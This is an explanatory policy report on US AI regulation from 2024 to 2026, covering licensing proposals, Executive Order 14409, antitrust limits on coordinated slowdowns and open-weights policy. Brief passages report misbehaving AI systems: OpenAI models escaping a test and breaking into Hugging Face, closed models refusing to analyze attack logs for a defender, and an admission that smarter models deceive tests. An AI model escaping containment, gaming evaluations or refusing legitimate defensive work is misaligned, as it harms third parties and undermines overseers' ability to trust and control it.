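Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and ran what may be the largest federal licensing program, with more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalled that licenses once required broadcasters to promote fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually persuaded regulators to weaken or drop those requirements, and the licenses came to protect the businesses that held them.

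This is good evidence of regulatory capture, but weaker evidence that AI licenses would shut out competitors. The FCC has to turn some applicants away because two stations cannot share a frequency in the same place, but an AI agency could license every applicant that met its requirements. Anderljung and colleagues also foresaw the danger of capture and suggested waiting periods before a former regulator could work for a regulated company. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have imposed strict conflict-of-interest rules.

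Wheeler also thought a license for the biggest models would miss most of the harm. Someone can commit fraud with a small free model, and a bank can discriminate with an old one. He preferred rules about effects, citing Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio interference however its maker designed it. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) likewise recommended incident reports and third-party audits, and warned that an AI "super-regulator" would overlap with agencies that already had authority over AI.

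Andreessen Horowitz also tells lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI, not the development of models. But Wheeler wanted a new federal agency with power over every AI provider, which is far more government than the firm would accept. AI ethics critics disagreed with the firm even more. In August 2023, the AI Now Institute and two allied groups proposed requiring companies to prove, at each stage of a system's life, that it is not harmful. That requirement is close to a license in substance, but many of these critics distrusted a license that OpenAI had asked for.

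### Executive Order 14409 and the June restrictions

The White House took the government's first step toward licensing when it asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. Anthropic had announced the model in April 2026 and given access to selected organizations. Officials feared that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both more customers and the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

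Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials were publicly talking about an "FDA for AI". Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other tech figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

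The order directed security agencies to build a classified benchmark for testing AI models' hacking abilities and to decide which results would make a model a "covered frontier model". It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer could use the framework to ask whether an unreleased model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received the model, and help choose those partners. A separate clause ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

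Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains why developers would find it hard to stay out of the framework. Because the benchmark is classified, a company must ask to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps decide who gets early access, which gives companies a commercial reason to cooperate.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave them a stronger reason. On June 12 it applied export controls to Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and told the company to bar foreign nationals from using them. Because a company that sells an online service to the public cannot reliably check every user's citizenship, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. It later restored Mythos for a small group of approved cyber defenders.

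Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI had agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it. Companies now faced an approval process with no public standards and no appeal procedure set by statute.

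### A better gate or none

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the danger was presidential power. It accepted that the action on Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objected that a president could act in secret and play favorites. In one of its hypothetical cases, the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, gets a new model before an election.

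Most critics in 2023 had feared that companies would control the regulator, but the center feared presidential control of the companies. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk".

The center proposes a law that would let the president temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It regards the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at such a law. Access to the courts would be a real change, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of litigation risks, concluded that the First Amendment might protect some models or their outputs but would not rule out regulation. Under a licensing law, however, the government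 would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because due process protects such interests.

Engine, an advocacy group for startups, complained that the Anthropic models were offline for almost three weeks, which disrupted every business that had built on them. In *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, written while some officials were also pushing for limits on Chinese open-weights models, Engine said that the security concerns had merit and that export controls could be valid tools. It asked for a predictable and accountable process, with restrictions in proportion to the risk.

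The center would write such a process into law and Engine would make it predictable, but Andreessen's 2023 essay rules it out. He wanted big AI companies to build as fast as they could, startups to compete with them freely, and open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers.

| Critic | Checks before release | Government power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | Yes, set by statute | Yes, temporarily and subject to court review |
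| Engine | Wants one predictable process | Acceptable if proportionate |
| AI Frontiers commentary | Outside evaluation, if necessary | Last resort only |
| Tom Wheeler | Standards for all providers, with an agency to enforce them | Opposes licenses |
| Marc Andreessen | No | No; existing laws already cover most misuse |

All five could oppose the unpublished framework, but only some could support the same replacement. The center and Engine agree most closely, since both accept that government may sometimes restrict a model and want to know the rules in advance. But a startup might prefer a quick decision to one that takes a year to pass through the courts.

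### Amodei's outline and Sacks's reply

On November 30, 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a stronger statute than most of these critics would accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and instead outlined five principles for legislation.

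Companies would assess the risks of every new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine it for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly an employee's access. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help develop its successors. The last principle concerns the pace of the whole industry. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Amodei would have a qualified agency block models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

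Under the plan, the government could stop internal training as well as commercial release if a model posed an unacceptable risk. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had reason to care about such a process after June. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, called the plan close to "a license to train", which makes it a later version of the 2023 development license.

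Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called licensing "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs could absorb the rules' fixed costs, especially if each sold a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the "long tail" of small custom models that businesses are adopting.

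Whether Sacks is right depends on what counts as a frontier model. Amodei's principles apply only to frontier models, so a company that adapts a small model to sort its invoices should have nothing to file. Sacks would have a strong case if every modified copy of a frontier model needed its own assessment. Carpenter and Ezell warn in *An FDA for AI?* that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly if lawmakers applied it too simply. The comparison with drugs fails, for example, when developers modify a model. An approved pill contains the same drug in every pharmacy, but developers had shared 140,000 variants of Llama by August 2025.

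Exempting the variants would address Sacks's objection, but it would also let a frontier model's dangerous abilities spread through its copies. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. A law that covered these models, however, would burden small developers.

Others on the right doubted that any regulator could do the job. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) points out that the government has studied plane crashes and drug reactions for decades but has nothing comparable for AI. It also cites against Amodei his own admissions in September that smarter models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside them. This is a serious objection to licensing based on test results. But it applies equally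 to the tests that companies run on their own models, so it cannot show that releases are safer without a regulator. A catastrophic-risk advocate would take the same admissions as a reason to stop training.

Many on the left who want regulation distrusted Anthropic as an advocate for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed and urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both were responding to Amodei's first essay, in September. His second partly answers them, since it would leave the decisions to Congress and an agency. Anthropic also said that it had delayed training its next model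 from November to January. It lost time by doing so, though a company can accept a real loss and still gain from rules that hurt its rivals more.

Altman had moved away from the idea he launched. On the same day as Amodei's essay, he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on the capability of superintelligence, which labs would raise only as they proved their safeguards. According to Parekh, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. The leading labs had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Amodei objects to relying on such promises because he thinks a single company could endanger the public by breaking them.

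Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a licensing law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favor light-touch rules. Opponents of any form of licensing could probably block a stronger bill with the president's help, but that would leave Trump's unpublished framework in place, and with it a form of licensing that they like even less.

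## Shared concern about monopoly in AI

Startups and open-weights advocates opposed licensing partly because they thought it would protect the biggest AI companies. Antitrust progressives and AI ethics critics distrust those companies too. In 2024 all of them had an ally in Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. They agreed that a few companies should not control AI, but they agreed much less on what the government should do about it. In 2026 leading AI labs made that question harder by asking for permission to coordinate for safety.

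### Where power can concentrate

A company can gain power over AI at several layers of the industry.

| Layer | Strong companies | What control allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Choosing which buyers get scarce processors first |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Setting terms for labs that compete with the cloud company's own models |
| Data | Google, Meta | Training on searches, videos or posts that rivals cannot collect |
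| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Raising prices for startups that built on a model, or cutting them off |
| Distribution | Apple, Google, Microsoft | Choosing the default assistant on phones, browsers and office software |

Some companies have far more computing power than universities. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in 2024 that one company expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds.

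Cloud companies link the layers by investing in labs. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion to Anthropic. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, which agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's servers. The investor's net spending is only $1 billion, before the cost of running those servers. It also owns part of the lab and has a customer that will find it hard to leave. Enforcers feared that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were tying themselves to promising startups to stay dominant, according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*. But without this money, Google might have faced weaker competition from OpenAI and Anthropic.

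### Why three camps object

Antitrust progressives fear private power that voters cannot remove. Khan said in 2024 that AI was not exempt from the laws against collusion and monopolization. That July she and her counterparts at the Justice Department, the European Commission and the British competition authority published *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). It warned about control of key inputs such as chips and about partnerships that let large companies steer their potential rivals.

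Small firms fear being shut out of AI. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that fought licensing, campaigns for startups, which it calls "Little Tech." Its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, complained in The Information that large technology companies had used Senate forums on AI to lobby for licensing. Open-weights advocates worry that anyone who wants to build on a model without its developer's permission will also be shut out.

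AI ethics critics care more about who decides how AI is used. The AI Now Institute argues that companies with the most data and computing power can set the terms on which schools, hospitals and employers adopt AI. Two of its leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, advised Khan's FTC. Yet competition alone would not satisfy these critics, because ten companies selling software that monitors workers could do more harm than one. Critics like Karpf also see the commercial race as a danger, whereas an antitrust enforcer would normally want more companies to join it.

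### Do open weights disperse power?

The three camps came closest to a common policy on open weights. In a July 2024 statement, FTC staff concluded that open-weight models could "drive innovation, reduce costs" and increase consumer choice, as quoted by the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI. Two weeks later, Khan said at Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, that open weights could free startups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024).

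The statement also drew support from people who usually wanted less regulation. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, praised the FTC for relying on its existing power to punish unfair or deceptive practices. TechFreedom preferred this approach to new state or federal schemes. It wanted the government to leave developers of open models alone, whereas Khan wanted those models to weaken dominant firms.

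Sarah Myers West doubted that open weights would weaken the dominant firms much. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, she, David Gray Widder and Meredith Whittaker argued that "open" AI still depends on resources that a few companies control. A startup that downloads a model doesn't have to pay the lab that made it, but it may still rent Nvidia chips from Amazon. Chip and cloud companies gain customers if free models attract thousands of new startups, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Google all backed the July 2026 letter defending open weights.

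Khan acknowledged in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator* that building a foundation model takes a great deal of capital and that open weights would help competition only under certain conditions. The NTIA likewise thought that open weights were unlikely to change the market for advanced models substantially, because compute would remain scarce. The evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that open weights let startups switch models and bargain over price. They don't give anyone a second source of chips. A policy aimed at the whole industry would also have to deal with chip supply, cloud contracts and default settings. Open-weights advocates have less to say about these issues, and some of their corporate allies would stand to lose more from such a policy.

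### What startup investors want from antitrust law

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposes monopoly but is also wary of the agencies that fight it. In April 2026 the firm responded when the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comment on when competitors may work together. The agencies had withdrawn their old guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of Khan's term. a16z's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) argued that the withdrawal hurt startups most, because an investigation can be ruinously expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong.

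The firm asked for safe harbors, which are categories of conduct that the agencies would presume lawful. The safe harbors would cover shared tests of AI models, open technical standards, and warnings about cyberattacks and misuse. Companies with market power in highly concentrated industries would not qualify.

a16z proposed measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 4 × 25², or 2,500, while one split equally among 100 companies scores 100. The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The leading labs would probably fall outside the safe harbor if the agencies counted frontier models as a separate market, but they might fall inside it if the agencies counted all AI software.

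So the firm does want some enforcement, at least against agreements between large companies. But venture investors have less reason to want strict merger control, because they make money when a startup goes public or a bigger company buys it, and strict control removes some of the likeliest buyers. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, from ACT, a trade group for app developers partly funded by Apple, asks policymakers to protect small firms' access to capital, "including via mergers and acquisitions". An antitrust progressive would see many of those purchases as a way for dominant companies to eliminate future rivals. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so "Little Tech" does not describe its whole portfolio.

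### The left-right alliance breaks down in 2025

Antitrust progressives were also allied with right-wing populists. In April 2025 Steve Bannon called Khan "one of the more important political figures in this country". By November, according to Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance*, Khan was helping to lead the transition of New York's mayor-elect, Zohran Mamdani, and Bannon was demanding an investigation into whether Mamdani was in the country legally.

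The administration's decisions are better evidence of its position on antitrust than that quarrel, which was about immigration. In the same week, the Justice Department approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative populist think tank, said that some White House officials shared his worries about the companies' market power, but that the people who influenced Trump on AI did not. An FTC spokesperson replied that the agency was proud to support Trump's technology agenda and still held lawbreakers accountable, regardless of their size.

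The alliance had a weakness from the beginning because its members opposed the companies for different reasons. As Axios notes, conservative lawmakers had mostly used antitrust to pursue complaints about censorship. Many Republicans had less reason to break up the companies after they settled lawsuits with Trump and changed their attitude to his administration. Progressives still had reason to do so because they objected to the companies' size, regardless of the companies' politics.

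### When competitors agree to slow down

Concern about monopoly also conflicts with a central hope of catastrophic-risk advocates, that labs will slow down together. A lab that stops alone may simply lose its lead, but a joint pause looks much like a cartel, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, and labs that agreed to stop developing and releasing models would be limiting output.

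Even under the rule of reason, safety might be no defense. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were never their customers. A company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages.

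The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low | Rivals may carry on |
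| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Moderate | One lab's failed test still halts another lab's work |
| Labs promise one another to pause | High | Monitoring and penalties help to prove an illegal agreement |
| A statute orders labs to stop at set thresholds | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

Joint work that doesn't limit output is legally safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists shared testing, information exchange and pooled resources as examples, and there is wide support for protecting such work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asked the agencies for safe harbors covering AI safety and cybersecurity. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argued that the two goals can be compatible. Andreessen Horowitz would also protect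 shared testing, but its exception for powerful companies could exclude the frontier labs, whose tests matter most for catastrophic risk. It also wants exchanges about future output and innovation plans to remain "highly suspect", but labs could hardly agree to slow down without such exchanges.

### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

The legal problem became urgent on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress". He admitted that some of this would be "legally challenging" and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

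Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying users across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, which makes a subscription worth less (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). As evidence, the complaint cites the supportive replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted on the day of Amodei's essay. It also cites a July statement in which senior lab employees described pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

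Public enthusiasm for a slowdown is weak evidence of an agreement to carry one out. Antitrust law also generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or even an exemption, and that any lab may slow down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of catastrophic-risk advocates and seeks the remedy antitrust progressives favor. He said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

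A waiver from the FTC or the Justice Department might not have prevented the suit, because the agencies can promise not to sue but can't make that promise for private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Congress could exempt companies from those suits. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026.

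### Left and right against an exemption

Antitrust progressives and the Trump administration both criticized the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. On September 15 the FTC's Republican chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that he was giving a personal opinion. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which described the exemption sought as broad. The same month Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the anti-monopoly left in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a "ruse".

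This was a blocking coalition, and it did not revive the old campaign to break up large technology companies. Hanley and Rao wanted safety talks under a different structure "until real leadership arrives in Washington", while Trump had rejected the calls for regulation altogether. The FTC opened an investigation of leading AI firms that September, but Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* on the conservative site Townhall, presented its purpose as accountability and consumer safety, which is quite different from a monopoly case. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* also reported that a Supreme Court decision had left the agency as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

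Antitrust specialists were skeptical of an exemption too. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of them how the law should treat an agreement to slow AI down for safety. Most of the answers, published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert said that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" without clear rules. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers may not represent the profession, though it drew them from across the political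 spectrum.

One of them wanted the government to regulate frontier developers in advance instead of relying on the companies' own incentives. Felstead also considers a statute the cleanest solution, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Amodei moved in that direction. In September he proposed that companies coordinate among themselves, with government support where the law required it. By the end of November he had outlined a bill and was describing the same step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI.

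Such a law could satisfy both antitrust progressives who object to private agreements and AI ethics critics who want public authorities to decide. It would probably lose the support of Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes rules on AI development.

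## Open-weights models after DeepSeek

Before 2025, the security hawks who worried about open weights feared that China could download powerful models for free if American companies such as Meta published them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model about as good as the best American one, and by July 2026 Washington was debating whether to let American companies keep using Chinese models. Antitrust progressives had welcomed open weights as a check on monopoly, but the strongest open models now came from a rival power. In the debate, free-software groups, venture capitalists and almost every large American AI company backed the same letter.

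### The argument in 2024

In March 2024 Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, asked whether Marc Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. That month Gladstone AI, a firm that the State Department had paid to study AI risks, advised the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Reuters reported that November that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's early Llama models for a military chatbot. The case showed that the researchers would use American weights, but since the model was small and already old, it was weak evidence that they gained much from doing so.

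Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had answered this argument in July in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that China could steal closed models anyway, since a model fits on a thumb drive. He added that keeping models closed would mostly shut out startups, universities and small businesses. But stealing a model from a well-guarded lab is harder than downloading one, so open weights would still save China time and effort.

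The NTIA took a middle position the same month. Its report on open weights assessed marginal risk, the danger that published weights add beyond that of closed models, web searches and other existing tools. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds and be ready to act later. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, announced a week before DeepSeek's release, controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights.

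### What R1 showed and what it cost

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, under a license that let anyone use, change and sell it. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It got 79.8% of problems right on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, whose full version had been out for about six weeks. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, whereas OpenAI had kept o1's method secret. DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

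Much of the alarm came from the $5.6 million training cost of V3, the model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at a rental rate of $2 an hour. This covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek said in its report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded the substantial costs of salaries and a cluster, as well as the extra training that made V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Dario Amodei replied that month that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 fitted the usual decline in costs. As a competitor he had reason to play DeepSeek down, but his comparison was fair.

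The compute was modest too. V3 used 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the level at which Biden's 2023 order required developers to report a model. A rule based only on compute would have missed a model that nearly matched the best models.

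### Who changed their minds

Josh Hawley acted first, introducing a bill on January 29, 2025, that would have banned trade in AI technology and joint research with China. The penalties ran to 20 years in prison, and critics warned that they might apply to someone who downloaded DeepSeek's R1. Congress did not pass the bill. Hawley had already objected to the spread of American model weights in 2023, when he and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta to complain about the leak of its first Llama model.

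His bill treated using DeepSeek's app the same as running its downloaded weights. The app sends users' questions to servers in China. A company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything, although the model still has whatever its developers trained into it, including the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

The Trump administration endorsed open weights in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for leading American open models, which the administration hoped would become global standards, and let developers decide whether to publish their weights. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, already favored open models, but security hawks had more reason to change their minds. Once China could publish a near-frontier model of its own, withholding American weights denied it much less than before and might leave the rest of the world to build on Chinese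 models.

OpenAI's shift looks more like a change of tactics. Days after R1's release, Sam Altman said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 it published two models called gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. But it kept its best models closed, and in July 2026 it was warning Washington about other developers' open models. Meta, which had led the open camp with Llama, moved the other way. By February 2026, the EurAsian Times reported, Meta had shifted its focus to closed systems, though it still signed that summer's letter.

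### Kimi K3 and the charge of distillation

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times that of DeepSeek's V3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. A joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found it significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models.

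Within a week Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab that wants a model that is good at algebra, for example, can send a million problems to a stronger model, save the worked solutions and train its own model to produce similar ones. This takes far less compute than having the model find good answers by trial and error. DeepSeek did this openly in 2025, when it used R1's answers to train six smaller models and published them all.

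Kratsios did not object to distillation itself. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration accepted small-scale or authorized distillation but called it theft when a company did it covertly, on an industrial scale, through fraudulent accounts or in breach of an American lab's terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" in such cases.

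Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, doubted the charge. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), he reported that several people he spoke to could not see how Moonshot had had the time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, five weeks before K3 appeared, and the model was offline for almost three of those weeks. That makes heavy use of Fable less likely, but Moonshot could still have used older models. Anthropic had accused it in February of harvesting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. Masnick also finds it odd to call learning from Claude's answers theft, because Anthropic trained its own models on other people's writing, including pirated books for which it paid a large settlement.

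Labs can also defend themselves against distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a measure that Anthropic introduced in October. It stops users from editing the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to extract the model's reasoning.

### The letter of July 24

By then Washington was talking about a ban on Chinese models, and the industry answered with an open letter. Accounts differ on who organized it. Masnick credits Nvidia. Willison (2026) credits Microsoft in *Open letters about AI development*, and Shepard (2026) names both companies in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang became the letter's public face by sharing it in his first post on X.

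Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. It asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to compute, to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and to treat distillation as a normal technique, with targeted rules against unlawful copying. It never mentions China, though the models at risk of a ban were Chinese.

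An incident that month had supported the argument about defense. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), commercial closed models refused to analyze the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. The refusals hampered a defender, but closed labs could fix that by giving trusted defenders fuller access, so the episode supports open weights less strongly than it first appears to.

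Twenty-five companies and organizations signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, and the final list also includes Amazon and SpaceX. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI are listed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

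Many of the signatories stood to gain, not only the chip and cloud companies. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that companies such as Replit, which build on other firms' models, want cheap ones. One signatory, DoorDash, runs some internal tasks on Kimi.

OpenAI is the hardest signatory to explain. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both labs warning policymakers about powerful open weights. The New York Times then reported that OpenAI was privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models even though it had signed, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI said that Chinese progress was no argument against openness and that America needed a national framework for evaluating models. A company can hold that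 view and still lobby against Moonshot. But the signature is weak evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because the letter didn't mention China and OpenAI could sign it without defending a Chinese rival.

### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the most prominent absentee. Amodei wrote in a July 27 post that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

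His greater fear is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI and uses it for military dominance or repression. A ban on Chinese open models would not prevent that, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. His lesser fear is that criminals or terrorists misuse a powerful model. Open weights may make this worse, but banning American businesses from using them would not help much, since the people to worry about are seldom legitimate American businesses.

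He therefore asked for stricter chip controls, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as a counterexample. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defense would take years even in the best case.

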